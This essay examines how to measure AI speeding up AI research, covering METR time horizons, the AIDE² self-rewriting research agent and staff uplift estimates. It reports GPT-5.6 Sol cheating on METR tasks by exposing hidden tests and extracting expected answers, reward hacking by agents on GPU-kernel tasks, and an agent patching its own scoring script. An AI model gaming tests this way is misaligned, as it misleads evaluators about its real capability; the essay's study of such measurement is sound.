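Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into the three-term condition. They calculate the return to research from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples, because both staff and chips have grown at about that rate. The return is therefore about 1.

For the third term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score based on many benchmarks. Models trained with three times the compute score about seven points higher, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those seven points also triple research effort, or roughly 15% more effort per point.

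They have the least evidence for the term that describes a point's actual effect on research effort. The score rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude multiplied their output by four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%, and the authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also measures help with people's own tasks, which are only part of research effort. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening.

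Different estimates could reverse the first half of that conclusion. A more recent estimate, which covers all of AI training and not only its first and largest stage, is that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15% per point to about 7%, below the 9% observed. The conclusion is uncertain even with the original numbers, because 9% is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight, the recent figure would be about 17%, above the original threshold. Other errors would strengthen the conclusion. If Claude had only doubled research effort, for example, the average would be about 4%.

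A second way to estimate the missing term supports the paper's conclusion. If a company spends its money efficiently, the effect of one more point equals the resulting percentage increase in useful AI labour, multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older data suggest that a point adds 15% to 30% more AI labour. At the upper figure, a company would have to spend more than half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. At the lower figure, even the whole budget would not be quite enough. There are no public data on the actual share. It is rising quickly, at least at OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, that coding share must have been 1% or less at the start.

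The share of research tasks that AI can do is similarly hard to use. It affects the second term, but far from proportionally. Eth and Davidson observe that if AI did 95% of the tasks, people could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%. At 90%, they could put in only ten times as much. An assessor who misjudged the share by five percentage points could therefore misjudge the boost by a factor of two, even before considering whether the remaining tasks were short of compute as well as people.

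Once AI does all the work, whether the feedback sustains itself depends on r. Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. Their most relevant evidence comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2022, for which the research group Epoch estimated an r of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last; at the top, it would take a third less time. Epoch measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Eth and Davidson then adjusted their estimate upwards because such figures omit improvements made after training and gains in what models can do. Cunningham and colleagues' return of 1 would put a fully automated laboratory exactly on the border between slowing and accelerating progress.

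Davidson and Houlden modeled that situation in more detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They guessed that better software alone would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and they saw about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Their forecast doesn't corroborate Eth and Davidson's, since they acknowledge that both rely heavily on the same estimates of r.

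Better data would narrow these ranges, but Ord argues that it could not settle whether an explosion is under way. Whether growth heads for infinity depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, and a measurement covers only a short stretch of it. This is a stronger objection to forecasts of an explosion than to Cunningham and colleagues' test, which checks only whether progress would accelerate under present conditions. Ord's other warning, which applies to both, is that tiny differences decide the outcome near the border, and every available measure of AI capability is rough. He recommends that companies also report their generation times, which they could get from their own training schedules.

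## Testing whether a model can do AI research

Cunningham and colleagues had little data on how much research effort rises as models improve. One way to collect more is to give a model research tasks and see how well it does. An evaluator chooses the tasks, times skilled people on them, gives the model tools and a budget, scores the result, and infers what the model could do inside a company. Critics have disputed every step, especially the inference.

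Later benchmarks follow the pattern of three older ones, RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites all three as measures of the ability to do machine-learning research. RE-Bench has seven open-ended engineering problems, such as speeding up a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip (Live Science, *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months*). Most human experts can make progress on them in eight hours (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*). MLE-bench enters agents in past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset. PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce the results of published papers.

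All three benchmarks give the agent its goal, which is to speed up a program, make a model more accurate or reproduce a known result. They test whether the agent can reach that goal, but not whether it can find a question worth asking. They also become less useful over time, because newer models may have trained on material in the tests, such as the papers in PaperBench, and because the tasks become too easy. METR has put RE-Bench's problems into a larger set of tasks that is already almost too easy to test the strongest models.

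### How METR computes a time horizon

When models pass nearly every task in a benchmark, evaluators need a harder one, and scores on the two are not comparable. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed human working time as a common scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model itself works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

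METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours average to two. The model then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and limits its time and tokens. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

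chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both horizons for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later. Each model's two horizons determine k, which can be used to predict the model's success on tasks of other lengths.

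| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) | Predicted success, 2-hour task | Predicted success, 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 71% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 74% | 40% |

Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but the two are almost equally reliable on two-hour tasks. They differ mainly on tasks that would take a person a day or more, and METR has few of those.

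The human times are uncertain too. In the original study, METR stopped people after eight hours and left failed attempts out of the average, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. If slow workers were more likely to fail, the recorded times for long tasks are too short. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background an employee would have for each task. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the sample of people was very small and drawn from the researchers' own peers. These errors could shift every model's horizon without much affecting the comparison between models, so they matter most to readers who take a horizon such as "12 hours" literally.

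### Why the suite no longer separates the strongest models

To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little data for setting an upper limit. The interval for Opus 4.6 therefore extends to 60 hours. METR had enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January (METR, 2026), but by February it described even the larger version as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). Since May it has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

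Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. By Lee's figures, the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew from 4 minutes to 40 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, mostly within this flat stretch. Some of the early growth in time horizons was probably less impressive than it looked, which would make any later speedup harder to see on METR's chart.

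When a test set has too few long problems, evaluators can assume how a model would score on them instead of testing it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a problem OpenAI's Astra can solve without first writing out its reasoning, so its results are not comparable with METR's. To make up for the shortage of long problems, the calculation adds imaginary benchmarks of problems lasting 2 to 96 hours and gives Astra zero on all of them. That is reasonable for a model that must answer without writing out its reasoning, but for an agent with tools and a large budget, the same assumption would largely determine the result.

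METR chose to write new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's next results in November, based on tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and on more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

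### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

Longer tasks do not help if the model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

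METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

When cheating runs are discarded, the top of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. To see why the scoring can matter so much, suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in three and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% (two out of five) if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Because the fitted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, differences this large on long tasks can greatly change the task length at which it reaches 50%. Discarding runs also left METR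 with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

How to score a run in which the model cheated depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A manager deciding which work to hand over should count it as a failure, because the work did not get done. For an evaluator trying to find the limit of a model's ability, it is closer to a missing observation, because it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem properly. Counting the run as a failure probably understates the model's ability, and counting it as a success probably overstates it. Fixing the bug that the model exploited and repeating the run would be better, though a model that cheats often may find another bug. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so two evaluators using the same tasks could get different cheating rates.

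METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, it still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement was sensible, but the trend is weak evidence here. An evaluator who uses past progress to interpret an ambiguous result will tend to miss the first model that departs from the trend, and a test for recursive self-improvement most needs to catch sudden departures.

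### Scores without a ceiling

An evaluator can avoid a ceiling on scores by measuring how much a model improves something. Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. Its models achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. A pass-or-fail test would have missed most of that gain.

But a speedup depends heavily on how much waste the original code contains. METR has tested agents on code with much less waste left, from a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR started six models from the 78th record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run for computing and for running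 the model itself. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

METR wanted to compare these gains with what people would achieve for the same money. Interviews with two leading contributors, and a separate estimate by an AI model, suggested that each 1% of speedup takes roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement, with the agent cheaper below it and the person cheaper above it. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. With the full $10,000, people would have gained about 4%, much more than either agent did.

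Unlike a time horizon, this measure counts the cost of computing for experiments, which is central to the dispute over whether a shortage of compute would stop the feedback loop. But the result depends heavily on the human cost, which METR considers very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time went on ideas that failed, and they may not remember that time accurately. If 1% really takes people 32 hours, the agents look twice as good by comparison. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original.

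The results of 52 times and 1.5% can both be valid because the two tests leave different amounts of room for improvement. Anthropic's task leaves plenty, whereas many good engineers had already looked for improvements to the speedrun, so little remained. A frontier developer's training code is probably more like the speedrun, although a large company also has plenty of code that nobody has had time to improve.

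### A research agent that rewrites itself

None of these tests feeds the model's improvements back into the model or its tools. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that does, described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their company, Weco AI, makes software that turns a language model into a research agent. The software, often called a harness, controls which ideas the model tries, what it remembers and how it checks results. The experiment changed only the harness and did not change the models' weights.

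The system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash tries to improve code for a set of machine-learning, algorithm-design and agent-building tasks. Each task has a fixed dollar budget, so a new version of the agent cannot score higher simply by spending more. In the outer loop, a second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reads the grades of earlier versions and rewrites the inner agent's code. The rewritten agent then attempts the same tasks, and the system keeps the rewrite only if it raises the average score on data hidden from the inner agent.

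Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own product, built over two years by people, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Picking the best of 99 noisy scores favors lucky ones, so the more persuasive evidence comes from four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat Weco's product on all four, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the original tasks. MLE-bench was also among the four, so it can still distinguish between agents that run on a cheap model. But the version accepted at step 47 did better than the final one on MLE-bench and the weather problem, which suggests that the later rewrites did not improve performance on every benchmark.

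Srikanth and colleagues also checked for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. They asked agents to speed up GPU kernels in isolation, then checked whether the gains carried over to real training runs. The reward hacking rate was 55% for the starting agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for Weco's human-built product. With only 38 cases, the final agent's lead over Weco's product is three cases, so there is much stronger evidence that it improved on the starting agent than that it beats Weco's product.

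One accepted change may account for some of the rise in the main score from 0.703 to 0.778. A faulty scoring script failed every test case in a task whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that fixed this. The researchers note that the patch repaired the script rather than exploiting it, but an agent that repairs the script used to grade it can score higher without getting better at research.

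A self-improvement loop can sustain itself only if the improved agent is also better at making improvements. In the main run, Weco's product did all the rewriting, so Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate "ignition test" with the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop. They compared three runs of 50 steps under that agent with three under Weco's product. The average final scores were 0.780 for the agent and 0.782 for Weco's product. Three runs each are too few to be conclusive, and the researchers say that a decisive comparison would cost too much. It is still the right comparison, and a frontier developer could afford to repeat it many more times.

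In the experiment, Gemini 3 Flash did better research because the software around it, called a harness, improved. Scores on the other tests therefore also measure a model and its harness together. An evaluator who tests a new model with a mediocre harness may underestimate what its developer can do with it.

### Real research tasks

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in the summer of 2025, and 17 of them expected AI to progress from programming to autonomous research. One said that a model really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D". If so, tests of well-specified engineering measure most of what we need to know, but evidence from inside companies suggests that the remaining gap between coding and research matters a lot.

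In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said it was "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

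Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported results on tasks from its researchers' actual work. Between March and October, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times itself. The results can be consistent with the September claim, since an intern works under direction and the percentages count only unaided work. But a claim about tasks lasting days means little without a success rate and some measure of how much direction the system needed.

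In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. As a rough check, if OpenAI's two groups of tasks take three and six hours on average, fitting the kind of curve METR uses gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October. On METR's own tasks, GPT-5.2, an older model, had a horizon of nearly six hours. Some of this gap comes from how task length is measured, because a job that takes an OpenAI employee three hours would take METR's contractors, who lack the background, much longer. That seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

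Whether the gap is widening depends on which success rate is used. On the same rough curve, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is faster than the seven months METR found in its original study and not much slower than the more recent trend of about four months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17, which is consistent with Naam's claim of much slower growth at that level. But the calculation extends the curve well below the two-hour tasks it is based on, so it shows only that both sides could be right. Agents may be getting much better at hard tasks while remaining unreliable at easier ones, and a company that has to check every result would notice the unreliability most.

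Work can also pass an automatic test without being usable. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers reviewed code by recent agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and would have rejected about half of it.

METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may be partly because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

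The lack of an automatic check also limits the tests. Expert reviewers can assess a research direction, but they are slow and expensive, so studies that rely on them will tend to be small. These studies also need a human baseline, because many research ideas from people are bad too. The failure of every AI-designed evaluation is stronger evidence that AI does worse than people if METR's staff would have approved half of their colleagues' proposals than if they would have approved one in twenty.

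## Estimating how much AI speeds up a developer's own staff

Tests of a model leave out the people who use it. Staff decide which tasks to hand over, check the output and do the rest themselves, so a developer with a strong model may still gain little from it. Uplift is how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it. It can't be observed directly, because nobody can do the same month's work twice, once with AI and once without. Companies and evaluators infer it from counts of code, ratings of who did the work, staff surveys and experiments. Their estimates for technical workers in 2026 range from 1.4 to 12.

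### The share of code that AI writes

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported that the company's share sale filing gave a figure of more than 90% for September. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because the first is a share of lines merged to production and the second is a share of "contributions". Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not define "contributions", which could mean lines, changes or sets of changes. Anthropic also did not explain how much of Claude's code people rewrote before using it.

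Even if we knew the exact share of code Claude writes, we could not tell from it how much more the company produces. If Claude writes 90% of the code, engineers may be writing as much as before, with Claude adding nine times that amount, or they may have handed most of the writing to Claude, with the total amount of code unchanged. The share also becomes less informative as it nears 100%. If engineers kept writing the same amount, a rise from 90% to 98% would take the total from ten times the old volume to fifty times.

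Code merged per engineer is a more useful measure. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the filing, it put the average for the following quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Either the company changed what it counts, or its engineers changed how they work so quickly that output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter.

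Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes had some value, but Anthropic did not save four years of an engineer's time, because nobody would otherwise have done the work.

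Anthropic also sells the tool that writes the code, so these figures also serve as advertising. Its spending may be better evidence of what it believes. Since April, its internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding stock awards. But Anthropic doesn't pay customer prices for that usage, and a company can spend heavily on a tool without knowing how much it gains from it.

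### The share of research that AI leads

Writing code is only part of research. In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure that covers the whole research process. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. At AL5 it would find the problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no human involvement.

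IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company used a sample of its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages, to list about 15,000 research and development tasks. It grouped these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

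By these ratings, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5. Staff similarly told METR in the autumn that research advanced mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Claude was rating Claude, so the ratings may be biased. Using a separate model as the judge guards against some errors, but not those that both models share. The written records may also overstate AI's contribution, whoever reads them, because an agent's work leaves a full log, whereas a researcher may decide what to try next in a conversation that nobody writes down. Anthropic could test for both problems by asking researchers to rate a random sample of the 378 categories without seeing Claude's ratings, and publishing how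 often the two sets of ratings agreed.

The boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" is also hard to draw, because it depends on how closely humans direct the work. In August about two-thirds of the work was at AL3, just below that boundary, so a slightly more generous reading of "high-level prompt" or a modest improvement in the models could move the index a long way. The amount of supervision at AL4 is also unclear. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so even if they had all done nothing but supervise, each would have had five or six agents to watch.

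The index does not measure speed either. Suppose its percentages were shares of the time staff spent on each kind of work before AI. If the 26% of work that Claude now leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, staff would finish in 74% of the time, an uplift of 1.35. If the work at AL3 also took half as long, the uplift would be about 2.4, and more than half of the gain would come from tasks outside the headline figure. To calculate uplift from the index, an assessor would need to know how much human time each kind of task still takes.

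### What staff report

A developer can ask its staff directly how much AI increases their output. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was a fourfold gain. Respondents estimated how much more they produced using Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic thought the result plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

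Between February and April, METR surveyed 349 technical workers from inside and outside the industry, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked them how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and, in three differently worded questions, how much more useful their work had become (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question.

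An example shows how the answers can differ so much. Suppose a researcher used to spend the whole week on core experiments. With AI, the same experiments take half the week, and the researcher spends the other half on dashboards and extra checks that would have taken two weeks by hand. The researcher now does in one week what would have taken three weeks without AI, a threefold speedup. But if each hour of manual work on dashboards and checks is worth only a tenth as much as an hour on the experiments, the week's work is worth 1.2 times what it was before. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's polls think about the tasks they do now, which would raise their estimates.

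METR also found signs that people overestimate even the gain in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about earlier research in which developers had overestimated how much AI helped them. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, though it may have made them too cautious.

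The sample also has weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while response rates were much higher among its staff and their contacts, and heavy AI users may have been more willing to take part. The survey is still more informative about what matters for research than Anthropic's poll, because it asks about value and compares several versions of the question. For surveys inside AI companies, METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may give less biased answers than the people doing the work. Managers see which projects get finished, but they would also have to guess what would have happened without AI.

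### What happens when chance decides who uses AI

A randomised trial removes that guess. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of their tasks. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. This is why METR and others now distrust self-reports.

The trial is poor evidence about AI companies in late 2026. The developers used tools from the period of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some of their misjudgement came from inexperience with AI. METR then ran a follow-up with newer tools. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, concluded that recent models probably do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable for two reasons.

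Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk doing it by hand. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's tasks and doesn't affect the rest. If the developer withholds every task that AI speeds up, the trial finds no effect, even though AI cuts the total time by a quarter. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was larger than its raw data suggested.

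Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes the time for each task hard to interpret. If two agents work on separate tasks during the same hour, each task takes an hour, but the developer has spent only one hour in total.

A company could avoid both problems by randomly assigning whole teams to work with or without AI and measuring everything they achieve in a month. Teams without AI could not keep their favourite tasks out of the trial, and work by parallel agents would count towards the total. METR has suggested a similar trial for individuals, who would lose AI access for a month with some probability, but its aim would be to learn how much they value that access. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. Few developers in a race would agree to slow down half their teams, and a month's research is hard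 to score. But if the gain is as large as some staff report, even a small trial should detect it.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate uplift without asking anyone or running a trial. He started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code and asked how much more research each person must be producing. His simplest model is a standard one in economics:

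research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Other work includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If the amount of code rises by a factor of M and other work does not change, output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa assumes β is one half, so an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The calculation assumes that a new line of code is as useful as an old one, that AI doesn't help with other work, and that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. It also depends on the guess about β. Since the cube root of 8 is 2, the uplift is above 2 only if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding. At 30%, the uplift would be about 1.9.

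Kwa then uses a more general model to consider what happens if other work is the bottleneck. Its parameter σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. The model is the same as the simple one when σ is 1, while at σ = 0 research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would then free only the half of the week that researchers used to spend on it, so they could double their other work and would need only twice as much code.

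An eightfold rise is therefore impossible in that case if researchers use their time well. Kwa concludes that other work cannot be such a tight bottleneck. A sceptic could instead conclude from the same calculation that the bottleneck is real and researchers are producing a lot of code they do not need. The volume of code cannot show which conclusion is right, because Kwa rules out the second only by assuming that people use their time well.

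Between the extremes, the estimate hardly depends on σ. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so coding must have become much faster to produce eight times as much code, and they gain from the time it frees. If extra code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup explains the same volume. The two effects almost cancel at a factor of 8. But they do not cancel at the 45-fold rise that Anthropic reported later:

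| Value of σ | Uplift from 8 times the code | Time now spent coding | Uplift from 45 times the code | Time now spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 17% | 3.7 | 4% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 50% | 6.7 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 83% | 12.2 | 96% |

With the newer figure, the same method gives anything from about 4 to 12. The 45-fold rise may be based on a different way of counting code, but if it is comparable, Kwa's method has become much less precise in a few months. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring the share of time researchers now spend coding, including directing coding agents. Kwa also suggested measuring time to narrow the estimate.

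The more serious doubts concern the value of the code. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without access to AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they had it. At Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the simple model gives an uplift of 2.1. AI may also speed up routine code more than code where mistakes are costly. Kwa gets an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 after adjusting for this alone, and 1.8 to 2.1 after also adjusting for the extra lines.

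Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single measure. Rush argued that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of what remains has very little value, engineers are producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. In Kwa's simple model, that gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush was also less sure of the contributor count, because it includes anyone who has merged code in the past year and the mix of people may have changed.

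Kwa replies that wordiness cannot explain most of the growth. At the end of 2025, AI already wrote most of the code, and output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Within two quarters it rose to 8 times the old level, although the newer models were not much wordier. This reply answers the objection about wordiness well, but it is weaker on low-value code, because agents that work more independently make it easier to produce things that nobody needs. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another.

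His central estimate is 2.5, and he thinks an uplift below 2 would require very large discounts. In the simple model, though, a combined discount of two brings the uplift down to exactly 2, and wordiness and low-value code could each account for much of that discount. AI's help with other work would raise the estimate again. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise by about 14%, taking Rush's figure to 1.8.

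The evidence on whether AI helps with judgement is mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A second Claude, which knew how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always followed Claude's advice would avoid some mistakes but lose some good ideas, so the gain depends on knowing when to follow it. Overall, the code figures make some uplift very likely, but because of Rush's objection they do not establish a twofold one.

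### Why a twelvefold personal gain is not twelvefold progress

According to The Indian Express, by October 2026 Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They had reported half that gain a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The figures came from informal Slack polls and interviews. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because making one person more productive doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

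Even if every answer were accurate, staff doing twelve times as much work would not make research twelve times as fast, because the company would not also have twelve times as many chips for experiments. Kwa cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that a company's research speed might vary as labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a twelvefold gain for every researcher would make research 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times as fast. By the same formula, the company would need a staff uplift of about 3.5 to double its pace. This may explain how Anthropic could state in April that the acceleration due to AI was "well short" of a doubling while Kwa estimated an uplift above 2 from Anthropic's code.

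The answers probably also describe the work that AI helps with most. Suppose AI makes 60% of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 40% unchanged. A week's work then takes 0.4 + 0.6/12 = 0.45 of a week, so the true uplift is 2.2. By Greenblatt's formula, the company would move about 1.6 times as fast, which is closer to METR's estimate of 1.9 for the actual pace. However, the 60% is only an illustration, and AI may not be the only cause of the change in pace.

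Colleagues can also be a bottleneck when one engineer submits 12 times as many changes. Anthropic has found that human code review now holds up its work, and its staff produce far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue. An engineer whose changes are waiting for review may honestly report a twelvefold gain before any of those changes have reached a model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was more cautious than the polls when he responded to METR's report. He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

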